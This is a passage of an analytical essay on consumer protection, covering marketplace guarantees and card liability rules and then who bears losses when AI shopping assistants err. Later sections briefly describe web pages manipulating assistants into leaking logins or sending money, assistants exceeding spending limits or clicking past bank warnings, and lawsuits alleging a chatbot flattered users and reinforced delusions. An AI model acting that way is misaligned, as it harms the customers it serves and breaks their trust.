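A marketplace or card network earns a fee on every sale, so when a customer gives up after one bad purchase, it loses the fees on everything they would have bought later. The seller who cheated them may not have expected to see them again anyway. The marketplace or network therefore has more reason than any single seller to insure customers, provided its fee is large enough. If a marketplace keeps 10% of each sale and spends 1% of sales on refunds under its guarantee, it is left with £9 on every £100 instead of £10, so the guarantee has to raise sales by about 11% to pay for itself.

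Douglass, in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems*, says the American card networks adopted zero-liability policies in the hope that customers who felt safe would pay by card more often, though he offers no figures for this. He also thought cardholders could hardly be unaware of the promises, because the networks advertised them so heavily. Yet in the Boston surveys a few years later, about a third of Americans still rated credit cards as risky for financial loss.

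Douglass suspects that the policies cause some moral hazard. He cites a Canadian study in which 60% of people didn't shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching, and 37% didn't even when they believed someone could see. But the study didn't compare these people with others who would have had to bear the loss, so the guarantee may not be the reason.

As discussed in the first section, zero-liability policies can hide the effect of a legal cap. The law may also partly explain the policies. It already made card issuers bear any loss above $50 on a stolen credit card, so covering the first $50 too cost them little more. We therefore can't conclude from the policies that issuers would have covered customers' losses without the law.

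Debit cards would be a better test, because the legal limits are looser and the networks' promise adds more. Douglass notes that the networks' fraud rules generally differed between debit cards that customers sign for and those that need a PIN, although the same federal law covers both. But the signature cards also came with chargebacks, so a comparison couldn't separate the effect of the fraud rules from that of chargebacks.

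### eBay's guarantee and its sellers

Marketplaces are easier to study because they record every sale and can change their guarantees overnight. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when eBay, which already gave badges to reliable sellers, added buyer protection. It found that the badge became less valuable, presumably because buyers who could get their money back had less need to look for it. Sellers' quality improved, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. The study estimated that total welfare, the combined benefit to everyone in the market, rose by 2.9%.

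*The Impact of Platform Protection Insurance on Buyers and Sellers* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2021) classes the eBay study as a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a sharp cut-off, such as sales just before and just after a policy change. Little else changes in so short a time, so the method is good at isolating immediate effects but less good at measuring slow ones, such as new buyers hearing about the guarantee. The 2.9% welfare figure is less certain than the changes in seller behaviour because it depends on estimates of what each purchase was worth to the people involved, which sales records don't contain.

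Better information can also improve sellers' behaviour. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which some had used to punish complaints. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that the marketplace's overall quality improved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that more accurate ratings made existing sellers behave better without driving more of them away. The guarantee improved behaviour and also drove more sellers away, which suggests that it penalised the worst sellers more than bad ratings had.

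### How a guarantee could attract cheats

Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, argue that a guarantee can backfire. They studied Eachnet, which had almost 90% of China's online trade between individuals until 2003. In their model, honest sellers always deliver what they promised, and opportunists cheat when it pays. The argument runs as follows:

1. The marketplace promises to refund part of the price if the seller cheats, so buyers are willing to pay more.
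2. Sellers raise their prices.
3. Higher prices attract more sellers of both kinds, but the number of opportunists grows by a larger proportion.
4. Some opportunists who would have behaved at the old price start to cheat, because cheating now earns more and the penalty hasn't changed.
5. Buyers expect all this, and trust falls.

Step 3 is the least obvious. Suppose that a sale costs an honest seller 40 and an opportunist 60, including the penalties the opportunist risks. At a price of 80, the honest seller earns 40 and the opportunist earns 20. If there are equal numbers of potential sellers of each kind, and they enter in proportion to their profits, a third of those who enter are opportunists. At a price of 100, the honest seller earns 60 and the opportunist earns 40, so opportunists make up 40% of those who enter.

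This result depends on opportunists earning less per sale than honest sellers. Cai and colleagues assume that an honest seller can supply a good item as cheaply as a bad one, while an opportunist must either spend more on a good item or risk punishment. If opportunists earned more per sale, step 3 would reverse. For example, if honest sellers earned 40 and opportunists 60, a price rise of 20 would cut the opportunists' share from 60% to 57%. Step 4 doesn't need this assumption.

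Cai and colleagues also claim that the market itself can shrink, but this doesn't follow from their equations. Let X be how many times the price a good item must be worth to a buyer before they will risk buying it. X is high when buyers distrust sellers and low when a refund is likely. With M for the most that any buyer would value the item, S for the gap between the highest and lowest valuations, and c for the honest seller's cost, the model's equations reduce to:

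price = c/2 + M/(2X)

share of buyers who buy = (M − cX)/(2S)

In the model, the price and the number of buyers rise together. Protection always raises the price, so it must also bring in more buyers, and more sales at higher prices make the market larger. Sellers can charge more only if buyers find the offer better than before, even after allowing for the additional cheats.

The paper supports its claim with a simulation, but the simulation's numbers break one of the model's conditions. A seller who cheats faces an expected penalty of 2.72, but no seller can charge more than 1.85, so nobody would have a reason to cheat. The theory therefore supports the predictions of higher prices and less honest selling, but slower growth has to be shown from the data.

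### What happened on Eachnet

Eachnet changed its protection twice. The table shows the most a cheated buyer could get back, in yuan (RMB).

| Price of the item | Before October 2001 | October 2001 to August 2002 | From September 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 400 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The first change applied to almost every sale at once, so Cai and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from the site's rapid growth. The second change cut protection by different amounts at different prices, which let them compare goods that lost all their protection with goods that kept most of it. Their data include about 1.3 million listings by 77,000 sellers.

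On average, 54% of sales earned the seller a positive rating, and the share was 4.7 percentage points lower with full protection than with none. The gap was 7.9 points for goods above 500 yuan and 4.4 points for cheaper ones, as the model predicts. When Cai and colleagues compared each seller only with itself at other times, the gap was still 4.0 points. Most of the effect therefore came from existing sellers rather than an influx of new cheats, which favours step 4 over step 3.

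Ratings are an imperfect measure of cheating, however, because buyers who knew that Eachnet would refund them may have been less inclined to praise even an honest seller. Formal warnings to sellers rose with protection, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points from a base of about 1%, but negative ratings rose or fell depending on how the researchers measured protection. Across whole product categories, those with more protection had no fewer positive ratings and slightly fewer negative ones, partly because established sellers moved into them.

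The price result is less reliable. Final prices were about 75% higher with full protection than with none, far more than a refund promise could plausibly add. From September 2002 the rules didn't cover goods under 100 yuan, so expensive goods had more protection, and the price estimate doesn't adjust for each item's expected price.

The estimated effect on growth is also very large, with full protection roughly halving a category's listings and sellers. But protection lowered the share of listings that sold by at most one percentage point, which can hardly have kept half the sellers away. Another possible explanation is that listings of cheap goods were growing rapidly just as those goods lost protection. Monthly listings in the sample more than doubled between the second and third periods, and Cai and colleagues attribute the site's growth mainly to low-priced items. They allowed for a steady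 trend that differed with price, but a sudden boom in cheap goods would still look like a benefit of removing protection.

### Who pays for the refund

The two marketplaces probably got different results because different people paid for refunds. Eachnet paid them itself and couldn't easily recover the money because it had no secure payment system. Buyers either met sellers in person to pay cash or sent the money before receiving the goods. A seller who cheated kept the full price and at first risked only a bad rating. In February 2002, four months after the guarantee began, Eachnet introduced warnings, with expulsion after three.

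On eBay, the seller normally pays the refund. eBay's current rules in Canada, set out in *Seller protections*, also protect good sellers from dishonest buyers. If an item comes back used or damaged, a seller with a strong record can keep up to half of the refund. eBay also removes bad ratings that result from false claims. These rules matter because even honest sellers may leave if they have to pay for every complaint.

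A guarantee deters cheating more when the seller pays the refunds. For example, suppose a seller can charge 100 for either a good item that costs 60 or a worthless one that costs 10, so honesty earns 40 and cheating earns 90. If the marketplace pays the refunds, cheating still earns 90, less any income lost to a bad rating. If the seller pays and 60% of cheated buyers complain, cheating earns 30 on average (40% of 100, minus 10), less than honesty does. The guarantee also gives buyers a reason to complain, which makes cheats easier to find.

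The comparison isn't perfect, because eBay also operated in countries with stronger courts, and the two studies used different methods. Eachnet wasn't worse than eBay in every way. It checked sellers' government identity cards, which made it harder for a cheat to return under a new name, and published both sides' ratings at the same time to prevent retaliation. Those safeguards apparently weren't enough while someone other than Eachnet bore the losses from cheating.

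### When customers can see the guarantee

Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese app on which people sold home-cooked meals. On 15 January 2016 the app began to insure every order against illness from bad food, for up to 300,000 yuan, through a well-known state insurer. A software fault hid the insurance from the 11% of customers who hadn't updated the app, and the company took 20 days to fix it. All customers had the same cover, so comparing those who saw the guarantee with those who didn't measures the effect of seeing it. A legal rule that few people know about lacks this effect.

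Customers who could see the guarantee spent 11.74% more, by the study's main estimate. They ordered more often and tried more new cooks. The effect was larger for customers who had previously given poor ratings, and sales rose more for newer cooks.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Customers bought nothing on more than nine days in ten, and percentage estimates based on logarithms are unreliable when most values are zero. The study also estimates an increase of 1.10 yuan per customer per day, which is about a third of average daily spending, compared with 12% in the logarithmic estimate. The estimates for cooks are harder to believe. Cooks' revenue was about 4% higher for each additional customer in a hundred who saw the insurance, but a 12% rise in that customer's spending should have added only about 0.1%. Areas where more people updated the app probably differed in other ways.

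The customers with the new app were already more active, and the insurance began shortly before the Chinese New Year. If more active customers order more for the holiday, that would widen the gap.

Prices and complaints didn't rise, so the cooks don't seem to have exploited the insurance. But twenty days is a short time to start lowering their standards, and the study left out new cooks, the group that step 3 of the Eachnet argument is about. It also left out new customers, so it can't show whether the insurance led anyone to try the app.

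A guarantee can also fail to persuade people who see it. Roberts (2011), in *Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?*, studied an American website for used tractors and farm machinery that promised buyers their money back. The promise didn't make up for a seller's lack of reputation, in either the price or the chance of a sale. Roberts thinks buyers were slow to respond and doubted that the site would pay. The Chinese app showed a trusted insurer's name on its opening and checkout pages. That placement fits a point in the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), an interview about eBay's redesigned badge, that buyers rarely use information outside the main path to a purchase.

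### Holding the money until the goods arrive

Escrow protects buyers without paying refunds. Alipay, the payment service Alibaba built for its marketplace Taobao, held the buyer's money, told the seller to ship, and paid the seller once the buyer confirmed that the goods were as described. Taobao later overtook Eachnet, and escrow usually gets much of the credit in accounts of how Chinese online shopping grew.

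The account makes sense, because escrow solved Eachnet buyers' problem of sending money to strangers. It also avoids step 4 of the model, since a cheat who never receives the payment gains nothing from a higher price. But Taobao let people list goods for free, while Eachnet charged them, and internet use in China was growing quickly anyway. No published study appears to separate these causes, so the size of escrow's effect is unknown.

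Escrow has drawbacks. Honest sellers wait for their money, and someone has to settle the case when a buyer won't confirm. In February 2025, eBay adopted a similar system for private sellers in Britain, delaying their payouts until after delivery, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay UK Tweaks Buyer Protection Fee, Private Seller Payouts*. Buyers now also pay a protection fee, which *eBay introduces new Vinted-style buyer protection fee* gives as up to 4% of the price plus 75p, or as much as £1.55 on a £20 item. A buyer who wasn't worried about being cheated just pays a higher price.

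### Where the law still adds something

Economists have long regarded reputation as a substitute for courts. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes brand names as a private means of giving firms a reason to keep their word. A card network that broke its zero-liability promise would lose far more in business than it saved in refunds, so customers can reasonably rely on it.

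Customers most need a guarantee when a firm is new or little known, but such a firm has less to lose by breaking its promise, so the promise is worth less. *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* (Che, Katayama and colleagues) found that in eBay's car auctions a seller's own warranty raised the price, but by less when the seller already had a strong reputation. The law can help without setting the size of the refund. *Satisfaction Guaranteed* (Andreoni, 2018) found in experiments that a voluntary satisfaction guarantee let honest sellers drive out dishonest ones once there was some enforcement behind it, and that even minor legal or reputational enforcement could be enough. Courts that hold firms to their own promises may therefore do much of what a liability cap does.

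Voluntary guarantees aren't enough when customers can't tell a good promise from a bad one. The British bank Smile, for example, had a no-risk policy that excluded customers who forgot to click the exit icon. If customers don't notice such exceptions, a firm that pays every claim gains little over one that hides them, so it has less reason to be generous. A legal minimum gives customers basic protection without requiring them to compare guarantees.

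Private guarantees also change when they become expensive. Eachnet cut its cover after 11 months, probably because of the cost of claims. The meal app paid 1 yuan to insure each order, about 3% of the average order. If sales rose by 11.74%, it would have had to keep roughly a quarter of each order's value for the extra sales to cover that cost. In September 2016 it began charging buyers for the insurance. Customers who came because of a guarantee may find it reduced by the time they need it, whereas a government usually has to announce and debate a change in the law.

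Firms also won't volunteer to pay for losses that don't lose them customers. Before Britain's refund rule, the firms that received the money from scams generally paid nothing. The victims weren't their customers, so promising refunds wouldn't have won these firms any business.

Cai and colleagues suggest combining protection with punishment, as American "lemon laws" do by making the seller of a defective car repay the buyer. Such a law works when going to court costs little compared with the price of the goods. That may be true for a car but not for a £20 jumper, so a marketplace that can hold back the seller's money will usually protect the jumper's buyer better than a legal right.

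## Who bears the loss when an AI assistant makes a bad purchase?

When an AI assistant spends a customer's money, existing payment law applies. American customers are well protected if a thief steals the card or bank details they gave an assistant. If the assistant itself buys the wrong thing or spends too much, the customer will probably bear the loss, although lawyers disagree and courts haven't settled the question. American Express has promised to cover some of these mistakes. Payment companies' surveys suggest that people would trust assistants more with protection in place, but the surveys don't measure whether people would let assistants buy more.

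### From instruction to payment

Suppose a customer tells an assistant to buy running shoes in size 9 for no more than $100. The purchase has five steps:

1. The customer gives the assistant a way to pay, such as a bank login, a card number or a digital token that only this assistant can use.
2. The assistant searches the shops and picks a pair.
3. It places the order and submits the payment.
4. The customer's bank approves or refuses the payment.
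5. The shop sends the shoes.

At the first step, a thief may steal the payment details from the company that runs the assistant, or the "assistant" may be a criminal's app that collects logins. At the second, the assistant may misunderstand the request. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for American retail banks, imagines a customer who asks for five apples and gets five pounds, about 20 apples. A seller may also deceive the assistant. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* mentions studies in which an item's position on the page, or claims written to appeal to language models, swayed assistants' choices. At the third step, the assistant may spend more than $100.

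The bank is badly placed to catch these mistakes at the fourth step because it may see what the assistant spent but not what the shopper authorised. A panel at a banking conference discussed this problem in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

### When a payment counts as unauthorised

The legal caps on customers' losses cover only unauthorised payments. For debit cards and bank accounts, CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised payment under Regulation E as one that someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit.

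If a customer gives someone their card or login, a payment that person makes doesn't count as unauthorised unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, this exception applies even when a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed, and the customer is "fully liable".

Suppose the exception covers AI assistants, and an assistant with a $100 limit spends $400 on Monday. On Tuesday the customer tells the bank that the assistant no longer has permission, and on Wednesday the assistant spends another $300. The customer bears the $400 loss, and the bank should bear the $300 loss.

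The credit-card rules in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* have a similar exception, but they protect customers better in two ways. Customers owe nothing when a thief uses only their card details online, and they can withhold payment from the card issuer when a shop won't settle a dispute over goods. However, they can withhold payment only if they have a valid claim against the shop, and a shop that sent exactly what the assistant ordered has usually done nothing wrong. The right to withhold payment is also generally limited to purchases above $50 made in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and it isn't always clear where an online purchase takes place.

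The table shows the likely results for the shoe purchase if the exception covers AI assistants. It leaves out any extra protection from the bank or card network.

| What happened | Loss with a debit card or bank login | Loss with a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant buys $90 shoes in the wrong size, and the shop won't take them back | $90 | $90 |
| The assistant buys $400 shoes | $400 | $400 |
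| A fake shop fools the assistant, takes $90 and sends nothing | probably $90 | $0, if the customer disputes the charge in time |
| A thief steals the details from the assistant's company and spends $400 online | at most $50, if the customer reports it promptly | $0 |
| A fake assistant collects the details and spends $400 online | at most $50, if the customer reports it promptly | $0 |

The last two rows follow from the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A payment is unauthorised if a hacker made it with details stolen from a company the customer had shared them with. It is also unauthorised if a criminal tricked the customer into sharing the details, because the law does not treat those details as "furnished" by the customer. As a result, a customer who gives a bank login to a criminal's fake assistant has better protection than one who gives it to a genuine assistant that makes a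 mistake.

Cases in which someone deceives the assistant are harder to classify. If a malicious web page gets the assistant to reveal the customer's login and a criminal then uses it, the case looks like hacking, and the customer should be protected. If the page gets the assistant to send money to the criminal, the case looks more like an authorised push payment scam, which the American caps don't cover. But nobody deceived the customer, who could argue that the criminal really initiated the payment.

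### Does the exception cover software?

The bankers' association calls the exception's application to AI assistants "unclear, at best". The exception concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, so one could argue that it doesn't cover software. But this argument may not help the customer, because a payment is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the assistant is just a tool, like a web browser, the customer initiated the payment. If the company behind the assistant initiated it, that company is an organisation to which the customer gave the login, so the exception could apply.

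Customers may have a stronger case if they argue about how much access they gave the assistant. Someone who types a bank password into an assistant gives it full access to the account. Beliūnas (2026) argues in the financial technology newsletter *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password this way shifts liability to the customer under Regulation E. A customer could instead give the assistant a token that works only for that assistant and only up to $100. If a $400 payment somehow went through, the customer could say they had never given it the means to spend that much.

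Another approach is agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that an agent can bind a customer by acting within the authority the customer gave. This authority can be explicit, such as permission to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each, or implied, such as some freedom in filling a regular grocery order. By this test, an ugly $90 pair of shoes is authorised but a $400 pair isn't. Under Regulation E's commentary, however, customers pay even when a relative exceeds the authority they gave, so the test helps them only if this rule doesn't apply to software. The law firm noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI. Some participants at the bankers' association's symposium doubted that courts could, since the standard definition assumes an agent who can agree to act and owe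 the customer loyalty.

When the goods arrive, banks can also argue that the customer benefited. The white paper cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his credit-card account couldn't claim that the use was unauthorised. A customer who keeps the $400 shoes would have a similar problem.

The bank bears the burden of proof, so the outcome may depend on what it has to prove. If the exception covers assistants, the bank may need to show only that the customer gave the assistant access. If not, the bank needs evidence of what the customer told the assistant to do, which it usually won't have.

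Customers could also try to recover the money from the company that runs the assistant. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's chair expects businesses to take responsibility for the AI agents they use. But the bankers' symposium doubted that many customers would sue over small purchases. Legal fees can exceed the loss, and most online services have arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

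### Banks' new terms

On 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online banking agreement. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as treating any payment an agent submits as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The agreement covers about 70 million digital customers and makes them solely responsible for monitoring their agents. Several other large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants, according to the Swedish business report *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

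These terms may be weaker than they look, because a contract can't override Regulation E. If a court decides that the exception doesn't cover AI assistants, Wells Fargo can't use its agreement to make a consumer pay for an unauthorised payment. The terms could matter more for businesses, because Regulation E doesn't protect them. They may also discourage consumers from making claims they would have won.

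Some banks have gone further and block AI assistants. Beliūnas lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley as doing so in October 2026. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers say the growing use of agents could lead to litigation. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants that can't prove a customer authorised a purchase to block assistants too, using fraud tools.

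If many banks and shops block AI assistants, lack of access will be the main limit on delegated shopping, and a cap on customers' losses won't help much until that changes. A cap that made banks pay for assistants' mistakes might even give those banks another reason to block assistants.

Assistants could avoid the banks' restrictions by paying in other ways, such as with stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. The bankers' association's concern about this is reasonable, although it has an interest in warning against competitors. An assistant looking for the lowest price might choose a cheaper payment method that lacks a card's refund rights, and the customer might not notice until something went wrong.

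### Contracts with shops, and rules in Europe

A customer probably can't cancel an order their AI assistant placed just because they never saw it. UETA, the model state law behind much of E-SIGN, allows electronic agents to form a contract for two parties even if no human reviewed what the agents did. But it doesn't determine whether the bank has to refund the payment, or whether a shop or bank that must give a customer certain information can give it to the assistant instead.

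In the EU, strong customer authentication can stop the purchase before there is any loss to assign. Its code works for only one amount and one payee, but someone who asks an assistant to buy shoes whenever a pair drops below €100 doesn't yet know the price or the shop. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article for the payment processor Worldpay, says the rules as written can block such a purchase. Customers who approve each payment themselves have a chance to catch the wrong size or price, but they lose some of the convenience of having an assistant.

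Britain's refund rule wouldn't cover most of these mistakes either, because it excludes card payments and ordinary disputes about goods. If a criminal tricked an assistant into making a bank transfer, it is unclear whether the customer would count as the victim of a scam. An assistant might also click past a bank's warning that would have stopped its owner, which could put the refund at risk.

### What the card networks promise

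The card networks' zero-liability policies already help customers when a criminal uses their card. Suresh says fraud is reasonably well covered when the network has verified the assistant and issued it a token. It is not yet clear who bears the loss when a shopper says the assistant misunderstood, bought the wrong item or exceeded its instructions.

Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on preventing mistakes and identifying assistants. In *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025), a Visa executive describes letting customers set a rule such as "don't spend over 100 USD", which the network checks before each purchase. This should stop the $400 shoes at step four, before anyone loses money, but it wouldn't catch a $90 pair in the wrong size. Lobo doesn't promise refunds for mistakes that get past the checks. Mastercard issues tokens that link a particular assistant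 to the customer's account and instructions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Google's payment protocol could make disputes easier to settle, because it creates signed records of both the customer's instructions and the purchase. If the instructions show a limit of $100 and the purchase record shows a price of $400, the assistant made the mistake. The records would also protect shops from customers who regret a purchase and falsely blame the assistant, a kind of fraud that Suresh expects.

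American Express went further in April 2026 by promising to cover some assistants' errors. According to Allen's article on a credit-card website, *Can American Express's Play to De-Risk AI Shopping Capture a $500B Payments*, the promise applies only if the customer is eligible, the assistant is registered with American Express, and the assistant has sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. Musat (2026) reports that the company would instead treat a payment by a hacked assistant as fraud. When she wrote, the company hadn't yet published detailed eligibility terms.

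The $400 shoes should qualify if the record shows the $100 limit. An assistant that types the customer's card number into a website, as a person would, probably doesn't qualify because it isn't registered. Customers who asked for "nice running shoes" and dislike what arrives may struggle to show that the assistant made an error.

American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it issues cards, runs the network and deals directly with merchants. Visa works with 14,500 financial institutions, so to make a similar promise it would have to decide which of them, or which merchants, should pay. Musat reports that American Express will also protect merchants from chargebacks when the assistant was at fault, although Suresh doubts that the promise settles which losses merchants will have to bear.

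The maker of the faulty assistant doesn't appear to pay anything. Eachnet's guarantee had a similar weakness, because the sellers who cheated didn't pay for the refunds. American Express may have an advantage, since it could presumably remove a faulty assistant from its register.

### Would protection make people delegate purchases?

Most of the survey evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Worldpay, which sells tools for detecting AI assistants, found that 45% of consumers were ready to let an assistant complete a purchase, 50% would trust assistants more if there were fraud protections, and 95% had at least one concern.

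These figures show little about how many people protection would persuade, because the 50% may include many of the 45% who were already ready. The share of consumers who weren't ready but would feel reassured could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The Boston Fed's surveys also suggest that feeling reassured doesn't always lead people to hand over a card.

Other surveys show less enthusiasm. Allen cites one in which 30% of American consumers said they would let an AI agent make a purchase for them. He also quotes the consultancy Bain, which found that most shoppers weren't comfortable letting AI handle a whole transaction. Bain nonetheless expects assistants to account for 15% to 25% of American e-commerce by 2030.

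There is even less evidence about what people do. The bankers' association wrote in January 2026 that it was too early to tell whether consumers had used the shopping tools released for the 2025 holidays. American Express had handled thousands of AI-assisted purchases in its pilots by April, which is very few for a card network. Lobo reports that visits to American retail websites from generative AI rose by over 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but most of those visitors may have done any buying themselves.

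None of these figures measures the difference between how much people delegate with and without protection. The bankers' association draws a parallel with the 1978 Act, which it credits with giving Americans "the confidence necessary" to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. But debit cards spread slowly after the Act, which counts against this claim.

American Express could test its error protection by offering it to a randomly chosen half of the cardholders who have never let an assistant buy anything, then counting how many in each half go on to use one for a purchase. Comparing purchases through registered and unregistered assistants would be easier, but cautious customers may choose registered ones anyway, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the protection changed anyone's behaviour.

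## Which findings carry over to AI assistants?

The evidence from payments carries over fairly well to money lost through AI assistants, such as mistaken purchases and fraud. It applies poorly to wrong medical advice or psychological harm, because their causes are hard to establish and a refund can't undo them. Fear doesn't seem to stop most people from trying AI, since more than a billion people use it and many of them say they don't trust it. It may matter more when people decide whether to let an assistant spend their money.

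### The trust argument for the AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, partly on the argument that rules would speed up the use of AI. The argument goes back to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which called trustworthiness "a prerequisite for its uptake". Article 1 of the Act aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", as quoted in the critical essay *Beyond Trustworthy AI*.

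Technology companies worry that rules will slow adoption. CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members build AI services, asked British regulators for a framework in which "specific harms are addressed without discouraging adoption". CCIA also wants consumers to adopt trustworthy AI with confidence, so it shares an aim with supporters of consumer trust rules but disagrees with them about which rules serve it. Each side can cite evidence from data-protection law. Californians turned to online lenders slightly more after their state's privacy act, while the smallest European websites lost a fifth of their visits after the GDPR.

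The claim that trust is a prerequisite for using AI is wrong if it means that people won't use AI until they trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, reports that OpenAI's tools gained over 100 million users within two months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A more careful version of the claim is that people will use AI sooner, or for more important things, if the law protects them.

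Nobody can test that version on the AI Act yet. The Act came into force for many purposes only in August 2026, according to YouGov's *As new EU rules on AI come into force*, and some rules for high-risk systems start in 2027 or 2028, according to UserTesting's *How to build customer trust under the EU AI Act*. Unlike a liability cap, the Act doesn't promise customers a refund. It mostly places duties on companies that build or use AI systems, so the most similar payment rule is Europe's requirement for two-factor checks.

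### When protection worked for payments

Five conditions seem to have mattered for payment rules. No study varied them one at a time, so this is an inference from the cases in the earlier sections.

1. The loss is in money, so a refund can undo most of it.
2. Someone can verify the loss. British banks could dismiss "phantom withdrawals" for years because customers had no way to show what had happened.
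3. A solvent intermediary can spread the loss over many customers. Card issuers could do this, but the Chinese marketplace Eachnet soon cut its guarantee.
4. Customers know about the rule. Few British consumers had heard of the scam refund rule in its first year.
5. Fear is the binding constraint. In the Boston simulations, making a payment method seem much safer won over only a minority of the people who didn't have it.

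Losses are easiest to spread when they happen independently. Suppose a bank has a million customers, each with a 0.2% chance of losing $1,000 in a year. It can budget $2 million for about 2,000 claims, because the number will rarely fall outside 1,900 to 2,100. But an AI assistant runs the same software for everybody. If a faulty update makes 5% of its million users lose $1,000 in the same week, the company owes $50 million at once. The card system has absorbed large shocks, such as the theft of card data from Target, but a start-up that sells an AI assistant may not be able to absorb a shock like that.

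### Five harms compared

The table applies the conditions to five harms that AI assistants might cause. The entries are judgments, and some could change as the law and the products develop.

| Harm | Is the loss in money? | Can someone verify it? | Can a company spread it? | Do customers know of a rule? | Does fear hold people back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken purchase | yes | if there is a record of the instructions | yes | no, the law is unsettled | perhaps |
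| Fraud through a deceived assistant | yes | usually | yes, but one trick could hit many users | few | perhaps |
| Leaked personal data | rarely | the leak, but seldom the harm | partly | some | for some people |
| Wrong medical or legal advice | sometimes | the advice, but seldom its effect | partly | few | doubtful, as many already ask |
| Psychological harm | no | very hard | unclear | few | unlikely |

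The findings carry over best to mistaken purchases and fraud, and American Express's promise to cover some assistants' errors shows that a company can take on at least part of the loss. But customers may be wrong about who pays. Vaughn (2026), in the trade-press article *73% Use AI for Shopping. 55% Won't Let It Buy Anything*, reports that 50.8% of consumers expect AI platforms to bear the liability when an assistant goes wrong. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* describes terms that place it on the customer. American payment card holders tended to underrate their protection. If people overrate their protection with AI assistants, a new rule will reassure them less, because they already assume they are protected.

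Harm from leaked data is harder to remedy. A company can often confirm that a leak happened, but a person whose medical history leaks may never know whether they lost or didn't get a job because of it. A law can set a fixed payment for each leak so that people don't have to prove harm, but the payment can't make the information private again.

When an assistant gives bad advice, it is hard to work out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of winning a £10,000 legal claim, but misses the deadline because an assistant gave them the wrong date. The average loss from such a mistake is £4,000, but this person has lost either £10,000 or nothing, and nobody will ever know which. Courts and insurers deal with such cases when a doctor or lawyer makes the mistake, but the process is slow and expensive, whereas a bank can refund a stolen £4,000 within days.

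### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Iowa's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states allege that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions and helping them plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* 2026).

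OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. We can learn little from averages here, since the lawsuits are about a small number of vulnerable people who may use it very differently.

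Population figures wouldn't settle whether chatbots cause mental-health crises either. Suppose one in a thousand users would have a serious crisis in a given year with or without a chatbot. Among a billion users, that is a million people, many of whom will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. If chatbots caused another 10,000 serious crises, the total would rise by only 1%, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

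Individual cases of possible harm are better documented than most, because transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote. But a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, so the transcript doesn't show what they would have done without it. Researchers can't randomly expose people to harmful conversations, but a company could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare their results with those of other users. It would have to be willing to publish the comparison.

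The states sued under consumer protection laws, which lets them argue that OpenAI misled people about safety. This is generally easier to prove than a claim that a conversation caused a particular death. Such a case can lead to product changes without establishing what caused the harm. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction. Under a refund rule, by contrast, someone has to decide in every case whether the product caused the person's loss.

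If the states are right, some users trusted ChatGPT too much. A rule that made people feel safer without making the chatbot safer could then increase the harm. Payment rules carry less of this risk, because a customer who trusts their card too much still gets their money back.

### Is fear holding people back?

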